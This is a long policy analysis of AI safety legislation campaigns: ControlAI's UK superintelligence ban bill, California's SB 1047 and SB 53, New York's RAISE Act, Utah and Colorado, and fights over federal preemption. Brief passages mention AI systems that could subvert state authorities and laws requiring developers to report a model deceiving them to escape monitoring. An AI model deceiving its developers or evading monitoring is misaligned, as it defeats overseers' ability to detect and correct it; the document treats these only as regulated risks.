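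NC12 would have given ministers a way to respond to an emergency. Sobel's next proposal, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, would make it a crime to build the most dangerous systems. Sobel introduced the bill under the Ten Minute Rule on September 8, 2026, as Stan reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026). In *UK ASI Draft Bill*, ControlAI says it wrote the bill with help from a parliamentary lawyer, Daniel Greenberg, and presents it as a first step towards an international agreement.

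The published draft, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage the UK's security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" human authorities. These authorities are the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quotes almost the same definition from the bill that Sobel introduced.

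This definition avoids the need to measure intelligence or to set a computing-power threshold, which could become outdated as developers learn to train models more efficiently. A system that designs medicines would be legal however intelligent it was, provided it could not overpower the state. The drawback is that nobody can confirm that a system meets the definition until someone has built it, and by then a ban on building it has failed.

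The draft therefore also restricts what it calls precursors to superintelligence. Companies that supply large amounts of computing power would have to keep a register of their customers and report suspected offences. Developers would have to take precautions, such as filtering training data, against materially improving an AI system's ability to do any of four things without meaningful human control:

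- break into computer systems
- manipulate people into causing serious harm
- acquire money
- develop weapons or other dangerous technology.

The draft would also ban work intended to let AI systems do AI research largely on their own. An individual who intentionally or recklessly developed superintelligence could face life imprisonment. A company could face a fine of £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, and the court would normally have to order the model destroyed.

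These precursor rules would affect today's developers much more than the ban itself would. Automating AI research would carry the same maximum penalties as building superintelligence. If a company's work materially improved a model's hacking ability, a court would presume that it had created a substantial risk, although prosecutors would still have to show that the company had ignored that risk or unreasonably gone ahead. Security defenders also use hacking skills to find and fix flaws. An MP who favours banning superintelligence might still hesitate over these clauses, particularly because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

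Three days after Sobel introduced the bill, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking the government to support it. They also asked him to seek an international agreement during the UK's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies. The signatories included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service.

The Commons scheduled the bill's second reading, the first full debate on its principles, for November 13, but that debate probably did not happen. *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) previewed a backbench debate due six days later and described it as the first on the subject in the Commons chamber. The bill is therefore most likely still waiting for its second reading. The government's refusal to back it makes further progress unlikely, as Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While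 UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* predicted before the scheduled date.

A bill like this can still help campaigners because it forces the government to explain its refusal and gives supporters a specific text to defend. Sobel has argued that it would make ministers confront the threat.

### The government's position

Labour promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models." It has not yet introduced such a bill under Keir Starmer or Burnham. When an MP asked for a timetable in January 2026, the minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government does not speculate about legislation in future sessions (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In July, a minister told the Lords that "we will legislate where we need to", but he or she preferred rules for particular uses of AI (Westminster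 Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*).

The government made a small concession when Sobel introduced the bill. It would not support a ban but was "exploring" narrower measures on national security risks, Figueiredo reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). By then, Burnham had given Narayan a seat at Cabinet.

Narayan then claimed that the UK had in effect already banned superintelligence. At an event during Labour's party conference, the minister argued that the country lacks the energy and data centres to build it and that copyright law makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reports that Narayan therefore saw no need to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill."

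This argument is weak. John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, considered it an overstatement. Developers may train models on material they own or have licensed, and those who copy other material without permission usually risk a civil lawsuit rather than prosecution. A shortage of data centres is not a legal ban either, and companies could overcome it by building more.

By November 30, Prime Minister Burnham was describing the risks much more urgently. He told senior MPs that day that AI was at a "tipping point" and that systems able to improve themselves without human involvement had come much closer, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). He wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI at its summit in November 2027.

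10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists Burnham's four proposed principles. Humans should be able to notice when AI goes wrong and step in. Developers should tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, and the public should be confident that AI serves good purposes. The government also promised to pass the cyber security bill and create a Cabinet committee on AI, chaired by Burnham, but it did not promise the AI bill from the manifesto.

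The signatories of the September letter had made two requests, one of which was an international agreement through the G20. But Burnham attributed the new urgency to conversations with the government's AI Security Institute and the heads of AI companies, so ControlAI deserves at most part of the credit. The principles would also allow companies to keep building more capable systems as long as people remained in control, whereas ControlAI maintains that nobody could control a superintelligent system. The compact would have little effect without the United States, whose president dismissed the need for international guardrails in September.

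### How ControlAI compares with earlier campaigns

lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. They concluded that it had recruited parliamentarians at or near the fastest rate, with fewer resources and advantages than any comparable campaign. ControlAI certainly had a less familiar cause. Zero Hour began promoting its Climate and Nature Bill after Parliament had already adopted a net zero target. The People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on membership of the European Union, started when 61 percent of the public already agreed.

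The claim about speed is less convincing, because only about 46 of ControlAI's 125 signatories were MPs, who matter most for passing a law. The other campaigns did at least as well at recruiting them:

| Campaign | What supporters backed | MPs | Period | MPs per year | Staff working on Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Statement on extinction risk and binding rules | About 46 | 16 months | About 35 | About 3 |
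| Zero Hour | Climate and Nature Bill | 192 | 5.5 years | About 35 | 1 to 2 |
| People's Pledge | Referendum on EU membership | 87 | 12 months | 87 | 3 to 5 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask | Parliamentary motion for a climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | About 118 | 10 to 20 |

The yearly rates are calculated from figures that lgonza and the co-author collected, which date the start of ControlAI's campaign to December 2024. If it began in September, as García Martínez reports, the group's rate falls to about 28 MPs a year. It is also unclear whether ControlAI had the fewest resources. The People's Pledge had only four to six staff in total, and Zero Hour had fewer people working on Parliament than ControlAI did, though it could call on more than 75,000 registered supporters.

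The other five campaigns are harder to compare. Results UK and the Conservative Environment Network built groups of sympathetic politicians over decades. The Palestine Solidarity Campaign recruited local councillors, Greenpeace collected pledges from voters, and the Net Zero Scrutiny Group consisted of MPs organising themselves.

The Big Ask is the most useful comparison because it also sought a law that no country had passed. Friends of the Earth launched it in May 2005 with the musician Thom Yorke. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, and more than 100 organisations joined its coalition. A motion supporting a climate law was signed by 412 MPs, or 64 percent of the Commons. The government announced its own climate bill 18 months after the launch, and the bill became law in 2008.

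Signing an early day motion like this one takes an MP little effort, so the 412 signatures may not show deeper commitment than ControlAI's 46. But the signatories were a majority of the Commons, and the campaign had visible public support in many constituencies. Friends of the Earth also had 120 to 150 staff and campaigned on an issue that most politicians already accepted. ControlAI has shown that a few advisers can win support without those advantages, but it has not yet shown that such support leads to a law.

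The sample also cannot show how often signatures lead to laws, because lgonza and the co-author chose well-known and relatively successful campaigns. They list no law among the achievements of one of these campaigns, Zero Hour, even though 192 MPs supported its bill, about four times as many as signed ControlAI's statement.

### Would the signatories vote for a ban?

Signing ControlAI's statement does not commit anyone to vote for a particular bill. A Labour MP who signs it is only asking the government to keep the party's promise, but voting for Sobel's bill would mean opposing the government's position.

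Support appears to shrink as the requests become more specific. The 11 MPs who backed NC12 were about a quarter of the MPs who had signed the statement by May. More than 70 MPs and peers later signed the letter supporting a ban. They would be about three-quarters of ControlAI's Westminster signatories if all of them had signed the original statement, but some may have been new supporters. Neither figure predicts a vote precisely, since an MP may vote for an amendment without sponsoring it.

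The 46 MPs make up only 7 percent of the Commons, and they would not necessarily all vote for a ban. Backbenchers do sometimes rebel in large numbers. In October 2011, 81 Conservative MPs defied their party to vote for a referendum on EU membership, but that cause was popular and the press was sympathetic. Campaigns can also lose supporters at elections. The Conservative Environment Network went from more than 130 MPs to 49 after the Conservatives' defeat in 2024.

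ControlAI's supporters in the Lords, who also number about 46, could have more influence. The chatbot amendment in March passed by 55 votes, so a group that size could decide a close vote. The Commons would still have to accept the result.

### Other British efforts

Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, wants a broader law covering AI in every sector. He introduced the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill in November 2023. It completed its Lords stages the following May but never reached the Commons, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]*. He reintroduced the bill in March 2025, but UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2025) lists only a first reading, a formality that involves no debate.

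Holmes pressed the case again in a Lords debate in June 2026. Lord Harper, another Conservative, replied that existing regulators should apply common principles to AI and that the country did not need a single AI regulator (Parallel Parliament, 2026). A hospital regulator, for example, understands medical software better than a new AI agency would. But a general-purpose model can create risks that no existing regulator is responsible for controlling.

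Think tanks supply evidence for such arguments. In arguing for a bill, Holmes quotes the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI's effects on society, as finding current policy "increasingly out of step with public attitudes" (Holmes, 2026, *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill*). The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which studies extreme risks, mainly advises government. In 2024 it proposed a national system for reporting AI incidents.

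PauseAI UK relies more on volunteers and public pressure, but it has also recruited parliamentarians. In August 2025 it published an open letter in which 60 of them accused Google DeepMind of breaking a voluntary commitment on AI safety. Signing the letter did not therefore mean supporting a new law.

### ControlAI in other countries

ControlAI has begun using the same approach in Canada, Germany and the United States. In Canada, one staff member met 100 lawmakers in about nine months, and lgonza and the co-author credit this work with several parliamentary hearings on superintelligence. The group asks for more in Canada than it first did in Britain. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* calls on Canada to negotiate an international ban with checks on compliance. Its supporters include Conservative and Liberal politicians, and one MP signed on behalf of all the MPs of the Bloc Québécois, which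 campaigns for Quebec's independence. A party's endorsement adds many MPs at once but reveals less about each MP's views than individual signatures would.

In Washington, ControlAI briefed 18 members of Congress and the staff of more than 90 congressional offices in roughly nine months, with the equivalent of about 1.2 full-time staff. It has also shared a draft bill banning superintelligence with offices in both parties, Miotti wrote in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have since announced their own bill to ban it. Miotti welcomed their bill but did not claim that ControlAI wrote it.

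## Drafting and passing AI safety bills in US states

Safety-aligned groups have had their clearest legislative successes in US state legislatures. California and New York enacted laws on frontier AI in 2025, and three nonprofits formally sponsored California's. Helping to write a bill gives a group influence over its content, an effect that the experiments on briefings did not measure. But both laws are much weaker than the bills their supporters first backed, mainly because each needed a governor's signature.

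### How an outside group gets a bill passed

Only a legislator can introduce a bill, so a group first needs one who will sponsor it. A good sponsor cares about the issue, has the respect of colleagues and will spend months negotiating. In California, the groups found Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco.

An outside organisation can become a California bill's official sponsor. Sponsors typically propose the idea or supply draft text, find witnesses for committee hearings, collect letters of support and advise the bill's author on amendments. The legislature's bill analyses name the sponsors. For SB 53, which California eventually passed, the California Senate Rules Committee (2025) lists Economic Security California Action, Encode and Secure AI Project as the "source". In New York, "sponsor" means the legislator who introduces the bill, so there is less public record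 of outside groups' drafting.

Sponsors also have to show that a bill has support beyond their own movement. More than 50 organisations backed SB 53, including the state's labour federation, the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media and the University of California. Many of the others were small AI safety groups or start-ups, so the support was less broad than it looks.

Opponents send the author their objections, and the author decides which changes to accept to win votes or make the governor more likely to sign. A sponsor can threaten to withdraw its support if the author concedes too much, but it can't block an amendment. The governor can veto the bill or threaten to veto it unless it is changed.

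### SB 1047 and the veto

Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, its co-sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode (then called Encode Justice). The bill would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm before training and release. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in its analysis that the bill did not require a licence.

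The sponsors tried to win over people who found talk of rogue AI far-fetched. Nathan Calvin, then a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, told KQED that nobody had to believe in an "AI-terminator" to support the bill, because AI could also help people attack infrastructure by hacking or build a biological weapon.

Trade associations, OpenAI, Meta, Google and several California Democrats in Congress opposed the bill. OpenAI argued in a letter that the federal government should regulate frontier AI. Wiener replied that the letter had not criticised any specific provision, according to Longterm Wiki.

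In August 2024 Wiener accepted amendments, several of them close to changes Anthropic had requested. The amendments replaced a proposed regulatory agency with a smaller board, removed criminal penalties for false statements to the state, and limited the attorney general's power to sue a developer before its model had caused harm. Anthropic then gave the bill tentative support (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

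Newsom agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. In his veto message, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that its rules did not depend on whether a model was making high-risk decisions. He also wanted regulation to be based on more evidence.

Newsom's first objection was probably not decisive, because a year later he signed SB 53, which also applies only to the largest models and puts its heaviest duties on companies with high revenues. SB 53 differed from the earlier bill in how much it demanded of those companies and in who had recommended it.

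### The expert report and SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend a policy on frontier models. The group's three leaders included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed SB 1047. Its report, published in June 2025, recommended more transparency, reporting of serious incidents, protection for whistleblowers and independent evaluation of safety practices.

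The report gave SB 53's sponsors an argument that the governor would find hard to dismiss. In its letter of support, Secure AI Project matched each of the bill's main provisions to a passage in the report and stressed that the bill required little more than companies already did voluntarily. Senator Scott Wiener's office likewise described SB 53 as a way to turn existing commitments into law.

Wiener still had to give up several provisions to get the bill passed. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists changes made "to address opposition concerns", most of which weakened the bill:

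- Independent audits, due to start in 2030, disappeared.
- The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million.
- The revenue threshold for the strictest duties rose from $100 million to $500 million.
- The attorney general lost the power to update which companies the law covers. A state department will instead recommend changes to the legislature.
- Contractors lost whistleblower protection.
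- Several kinds of incident became reportable only if they had caused harm.

The next table compares SB 1047 as the legislature passed it with SB 53 as Newsom signed it.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed, 2024) | SB 53 (signed, 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 computing operations in training, at a cost of over $100 million | More than 10^26 operations, with the main duties only for developers with annual revenue over $500 million |
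| Safety precautions | Reasonable care to prevent critical harm; ability to shut the model down | Publish a safety framework and follow it; the developer chooses its contents |
| Release of dangerous models | Banned if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban |
| Testing | Risk assessment before release; annual independent audits | Publish summaries of any risk assessments; no audits |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
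| Liability | Attorney general could sue over harm or an imminent threat to public safety, and seek damages | Attorney general can seek penalties for missing or misleading documents, unreported incidents or breaking the company's own framework |
| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, then 30 percent for later violations | $1 million per violation |

SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of $100 million for a first violation involving a model that cost $1 billion in computing power to train. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for the smallest company subject to its main duties.

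SB 53's omission of the liability provisions in SB 1047 matters more than its lower penalties. SB 1047 would have let the state argue in court that a developer's precautions were inadequate. A developer complies with SB 53 if it writes an undemanding framework and follows it, even if its model later causes a disaster, although victims could still sue under ordinary law. SB 53 does stop companies from quietly abandoning their published promises, and it lets regulators and rival companies compare developers' frameworks.

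The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations still objected. They called the $1 million penalty excessive for a paperwork error. They also criticized the bill for leaving out small developers, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that a small firm can build a powerful model. The second objection has some force, and the expert report had warned against thresholds based on a company's size. But exempting small firms also answered the common complaint that safety laws burden start-ups.

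### Who deserves the credit for SB 53

The sponsors deserve much of the credit for the law. Encode and Economic Security California Action had also sponsored SB 1047, and within months of Newsom's veto they returned with a new bill by the same author. Without SB 1047 and its veto, Newsom would have had little reason to commission the report.

Wiener's contribution is hard to separate from the groups' because they needed a legislator willing to try again. Newsom had the most influence over how far the law could go. His experts' recommendations set the limits of what he could accept, and the final bill stayed within them but left out the independent evaluation the experts had favoured.

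The committee's description of the changes makes industry pressure the most likely cause of the late cuts, but it does not show which company or association asked for each one. The San Francisco Public Press (2026) reported that technology lobbyists had complained to Wiener about early versions of the bill, but that his office did not respond to a request for records of its contact with the industry. Legislative officials declined to release their own records.

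Anthropic was the only major AI company to support SB 53 publicly. It spent $200,000 on lobbying over the bill and told legislators that it already followed practices like those the bill required. It endorsed the bill only in the week of the final votes, after Wiener had made the main concessions, so its endorsement does not explain the bill's progress through the legislature, though it could have reassured Newsom that a frontier developer could accept the law.

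### OpenAI's subpoenas

Sponsoring a bill can also expose a small nonprofit to legal pressure. In August 2025, weeks before the final votes on SB 53, a sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena from OpenAI to the home of Calvin, by then Encode's general counsel. OpenAI demanded his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees, and documents about SB 53. Calvin made this public in October, after Newsom had signed the law. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that also supported the bill, said it had received a broad demand for its communications about OpenAI.

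OpenAI issued the subpoenas in its litigation with Elon Musk, who had sued over its plan to become a more conventional for-profit company. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's attempt to block the change. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company wanted to know who was funding groups that sided with Musk and whether they were coordinating with him. Calvin replied that Musk did not fund Encode and accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit to intimidate its critics.

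OpenAI had a legitimate reason to ask about Musk's money, since a rival's secret funding of supporting briefs would be relevant to the case. That does not easily explain why it also demanded Encode's communications about SB 53, a state safety bill. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, wrote publicly that the subpoenas didn't "seem great". But OpenAI is not among SB 53's registered opponents, and nothing made public proves that it meant to stop the bill.

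The subpoenas did not stop Encode from sponsoring SB 53 or the bill from passing. Their larger effect may be to discourage groups from campaigning for future bills. A nonprofit with a few staff may have to divert money and weeks of work from its campaign to respond to a subpoena, while legal fees are a minor expense for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

Kovacevich, of Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that the AI industry's super PACs are partly meant to warn politicians not to lead a push for AI regulation without consulting the industry. The super PACs targeted Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act with state senator Andrew Gounardes, when he ran for Congress.

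### New York's RAISE Act

When Bores introduced the RAISE Act, he wrote in a memo that developers should have a safety plan, let a third party review it, not fire employees who raise concerns, and disclose major incidents. The bill no longer included the audit and whistleblower provisions when the legislature voted on it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Bores's office explained that existing labour law already protected most whistleblowers.

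The bill that the legislature passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), provides for neither audits nor whistleblower protection, so the governor shouldn't be blamed for removing them. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two states' laws, treats their loss as part of the governor's rewrite.

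That bill was still considerably stronger than SB 53. It barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. It passed the Senate almost unanimously in June 2025, according to IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*.

Governor Kathy Hochul then had until the end of the year to act. New York governors can agree to sign a bill on condition that the legislature later passes changes, known as chapter amendments. This gives a governor much more control over the text than a choice between signing and vetoing, and gives lobbyists who lost in the legislature another chance to change the bill.

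After failing to stop New York's AI bill in the legislature, the industry groups NetChoice and the American Innovators Network pressed Governor Hochul to reject it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025). The American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz supports, also spent more than $100,000 on digital advertising. A representative of the trade association Tech:NYC wanted the bill to look more like California's.

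In December, Hochul proposed replacing the bill's entire text with a nearly word-for-word copy of California's SB 53, according to sources cited in Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). Bores and Gounardes had wanted to treat the California law as a minimum, Route Fifty's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025) reported. But Hochul reportedly threatened a veto if they refused her text, so they settled for adding a few stronger provisions to it. She signed the original bill on December 19 and the agreed amendments in March 2026.

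| | RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | RAISE Act as amended, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main test for a large developer | Over $100 million spent on computing power to train frontier models | Annual revenue over $500 million |
| Smaller models trained on a frontier model's outputs | Covered if they cost over $5 million | Not specifically covered |
| Release of dangerous models | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | No ban |
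| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, including events that showed an increased risk | Within 72 hours, but for a narrower set of incidents; 24 hours for imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Regulator | Attorney general and homeland security division | New office in the Department of Financial Services, with power to write rules and charge developers fees |
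| In force | 90 days after becoming law | January 1, 2027 |

The final version of the bill kept the 72-hour deadline for incident reports but narrowed which incidents must be reported. The original required a report if the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The final version requires one only if the theft leads to death or injury, and by then the thieves may have had the model for months.

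Both states' laws require a developer to report when a model deceives it to escape monitoring in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe, even if nobody has been hurt. They exclude deception that a test was designed to provoke. The San Francisco Public Press was therefore slightly too harsh in concluding that companies would generally have to report incidents only after people had been hurt or a disaster had happened.

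Hochul objected that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). This objection has some merit, because the bill relied on words such as "appropriate" and "unreasonable" that courts would have had to interpret, but it does not explain why she also wanted penalties 90 percent lower.

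Campaign donations don't settle the question either, because both sides raised money for Hochul. The American Prospect reported that venture capitalist Ron Conway, an opponent of the bill, and Tech:NYC held fundraisers for her, as did the bill's supporters. Bores co-hosted one of the supporters' fundraisers, which raised nearly $250,000.

Hochul had the greatest influence on the final text. Gounardes told the San Francisco Public Press that her office had insisted on California's approach and that "we could not get them to see our point of view". He also felt heavy pressure from venture capitalists. This suggests lobbying mattered, though Hochul may have preferred a uniform standard anyway.

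Bores and Gounardes can take credit for the shorter deadline, the higher penalty for repeat violations and the new regulator. The regulator may matter most, because it can consider adding reporting requirements without a new law. The groups behind SB 53 also influenced New York's law indirectly, by producing a text that a Democratic governor could sign without looking hostile to the industry. But the same text gave Hochul a reason to refuse anything much stronger.

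### Utah's HB 286

Doug Fiefia, a Republican who had once worked at Google, wrote Utah's bill, HB 286. It used the same computing and revenue thresholds as SB 53. It would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It would also have required developers with popular chatbots that children might use to have a child protection plan, and given whistleblowers a right to sue.

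HB 286 cleared a House committee without dissent. On February 12, 2026, the White House wrote to the Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

The letter probably did much to stop the bill, since it went to a leader of the president's party who could influence which bills got a vote, but the timing alone doesn't rule out other causes. The bill's terms are an unlikely cause, because they were broadly similar to those Newsom had accepted. The White House called the bill unfixable, so Fiefia could not save it in the usual way, by offering amendments in exchange for support.

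After opposing the White House over the AI bill, Fiefia won a Republican primary for the state Senate in June, taking 69.5 percent of the vote against a sitting senator. The result suggests that a Republican legislator can survive this kind of disagreement with the administration, though one primary can't show that voters cared about the bill.

### Colorado rewrites its law

Colorado shows that advocates can lose provisions even after a governor has signed them. Unlike the frontier laws, its 2024 AI Act required companies to guard against discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or housing. Governor Jared Polis signed it with misgivings and asked legislators to improve it before it took effect. They later postponed its start.

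Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department then sued over the law. On May 14, 2026, before any court had ruled, Polis signed a replacement that mainly requires companies using AI to notify people. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, objected that the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

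The lawsuits added to the pressure for a rewrite, but Polis had wanted changes for two years. The long delay before the law took effect also helped its opponents, because companies had not yet spent money on complying and no one could point to people it had protected. New York's law has a similar weakness until it takes effect in January 2027.

### How legislators vote by party

Republican and Democratic legislators had begun to divide over some kinds of AI law before any of these bills existed. *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024) covers more than 1,700 individual votes from 32 roll calls held between 2019 and 2022. It separates consumer-protection bills, such as those addressing discrimination or facial recognition, from the rest, which mostly promoted economic development.

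In their model, a Democrat had a 99.8 percent chance of voting yes on consumer protection bills, compared with 84 percent for a Republican. They found no clear party difference on the other bills. Votes on AI also became more partisan over the period, and faster than votes on other subjects.

Most Republicans still voted for the consumer bills, so the gap matters less than it may seem. But the study mainly covers votes on final passage, which leaders rarely hold unless they expect to win. A bill that Republican leaders quietly drop, as happened to HB 286 in the Utah Senate, would not appear in the data. The study also includes few votes on each type of bill and none on frontier models.

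The California Senate approved an early version of SB 53 by 37 to 0 in May 2025, with every Republican in favour. That version protected whistleblowers and included plans for a public computing cluster for researchers, but it did not yet require developers to publish safety frameworks. The Senate passed the final bill by 29 to 8 in September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Democrats held 30 of the 40 seats, so most of the votes against it probably came from Republicans who had supported the bill before it regulated developers' safety practices.

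## Coalitions against federal override of state AI laws

Congress can override the frontier AI laws that advocates won in California and New York. The White House, Republican leaders and much of the AI industry have pushed for some form of federal preemption since 2025, but Congress had not passed any by December 2026. Safety-aligned groups opposed preemption alongside state officials, child-safety campaigners, unions and some of President Trump's most loyal supporters.

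Overriding state laws normally requires a majority in the House, 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature, so this coalition had the easier task of blocking a bill rather than passing one.

Supporters of preemption have tried to get around this by adding a preemption clause to bills that Congress was likely to pass anyway. Once the clause is in, opponents need a majority to remove it.

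### The moratorium in the 2025 budget bill

In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, championed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of Trump's tax and spending bill. The bill needed only a simple majority in the Senate, so the Republicans, with 53 seats, could pass it without Democratic votes. The moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing laws that "limit," "restrict" or "regulate" AI models and automated decision systems, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. It included no federal safety rules in exchange.

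Under the Senate's Byrd Rule, everything in a reconciliation bill must concern the budget. Cruz therefore tied the moratorium to federal grants for AI and broadband, and the Senate's parliamentarian accepted this. But this gave opponents a new argument. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) reported their warning that states with AI laws could lose their share of the whole $42 billion broadband fund, not just of the $500 million meant for AI.

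Opponents of the moratorium came from both parties. Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now* lists 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and legislators from all 50 states among them. Republicans made up half of the 260 state lawmakers who urged Congress to drop it, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*. Unions, religious groups, the conservative Heritage Foundation and parents whose children had died after online harms also objected. AI safety advocates called the moratorium a gift to an industry that wanted to avoid accountability, WPLN reported.

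The conservative activists Steve Bannon and Mike Davis attacked federal override of state AI laws on Bannon's show as an "AI amnesty" and asked viewers to call their senators. Davis later told The Verge, in an article reposted by TechYes, that 3,000 people had contacted senators 9,000 times.

Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was the provision's most outspoken Republican critic in the Senate. On June 29, she and Cruz agreed to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt some state laws. Advocates quickly argued that a loophole would still endanger Tennessee's protections for children and artists. A coalition of more than 130 child-safety and consumer groups opposed the deal, according to *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*, a release from the Senate Commerce Committee's Democrats. Bannon and others complained to Blackburn's office.

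On Monday Blackburn abandoned the deal and joined Democrats in proposing to remove the moratorium altogether. The Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1 at about 4:30 the next morning, according to EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025). Even Cruz voted to remove it, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it.

### Did the coalition cause the 99 to 1 vote?

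The margin greatly exaggerates the opposition. A few days earlier, the Texas Tribune (2025) had reported that most of the Senate's 47 Democrats opposed the moratorium and needed only a handful of Republicans to join them. If every Democrat voted against it, four Republicans would be enough. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* names Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson among the Republican rebels. Blackburn would have been the fourth, and Susan Collins, who co-sponsored the amendment to remove the moratorium, the fifth.

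By that count, one or two senators could have decided the result. After Blackburn switched, the moratorium was almost certain to fail, and its remaining supporters had little to gain from going on record against their own governors. Cruz conceded that many colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter", according to *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down*.

Blackburn opposed the moratorium mainly because of Tennessee's AI laws and her long campaign for a federal law on children's online safety, according to Axios' *What the AI pause collapse signals for tech policy* (2025). But she already had those motives on Sunday, when she accepted the compromise. The difference by Monday night was that advocates and Bannon's allies had attacked it. This is the best evidence that outside pressure mattered, although she might also have had second thoughts about a hurried deal.

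Many Republicans were also sincerely concerned about states' rights. This explanation is only partly separate from the coalition's influence, because the governors and state lawmakers who made the argument belonged to the coalition. The principle was also not strong enough to decide the matter alone, since House Republican leaders endorsed another plan to override state laws less than a year later.

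Trump's silence probably helped as well, since a clear demand from him might have kept several Republicans behind the ban. Cruz claimed that Trump supported the five-year version, but Trump never publicly took a specific position. Davis told the Associated Press that he had texted the president and advised him to stay neutral (*How a rift over regulation doomed the big bill's ban*). Only Davis's account connects the silence to the lobbying, and as an activist he has an interest in claiming credit.

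The coalition therefore probably changed the outcome, but by far fewer than 98 votes. Its conservative members mattered most because the missing votes were Republican. Safety-aligned groups added to the pressure, but Blackburn did not cite catastrophic risk. She warned that technology companies could continue to exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives."

### The defence bill, the executive order and the White House framework

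Supporters next tried to add preemption to the defence bill for fiscal year 2026, but that attempt also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband money.

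A president can issue an executive order without a vote in Congress, but the order can't cancel a state law by itself. The administration has to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal statute. In May 2026 the Commerce Department still had not produced its list of onerous state laws, which was due within 90 days, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*.

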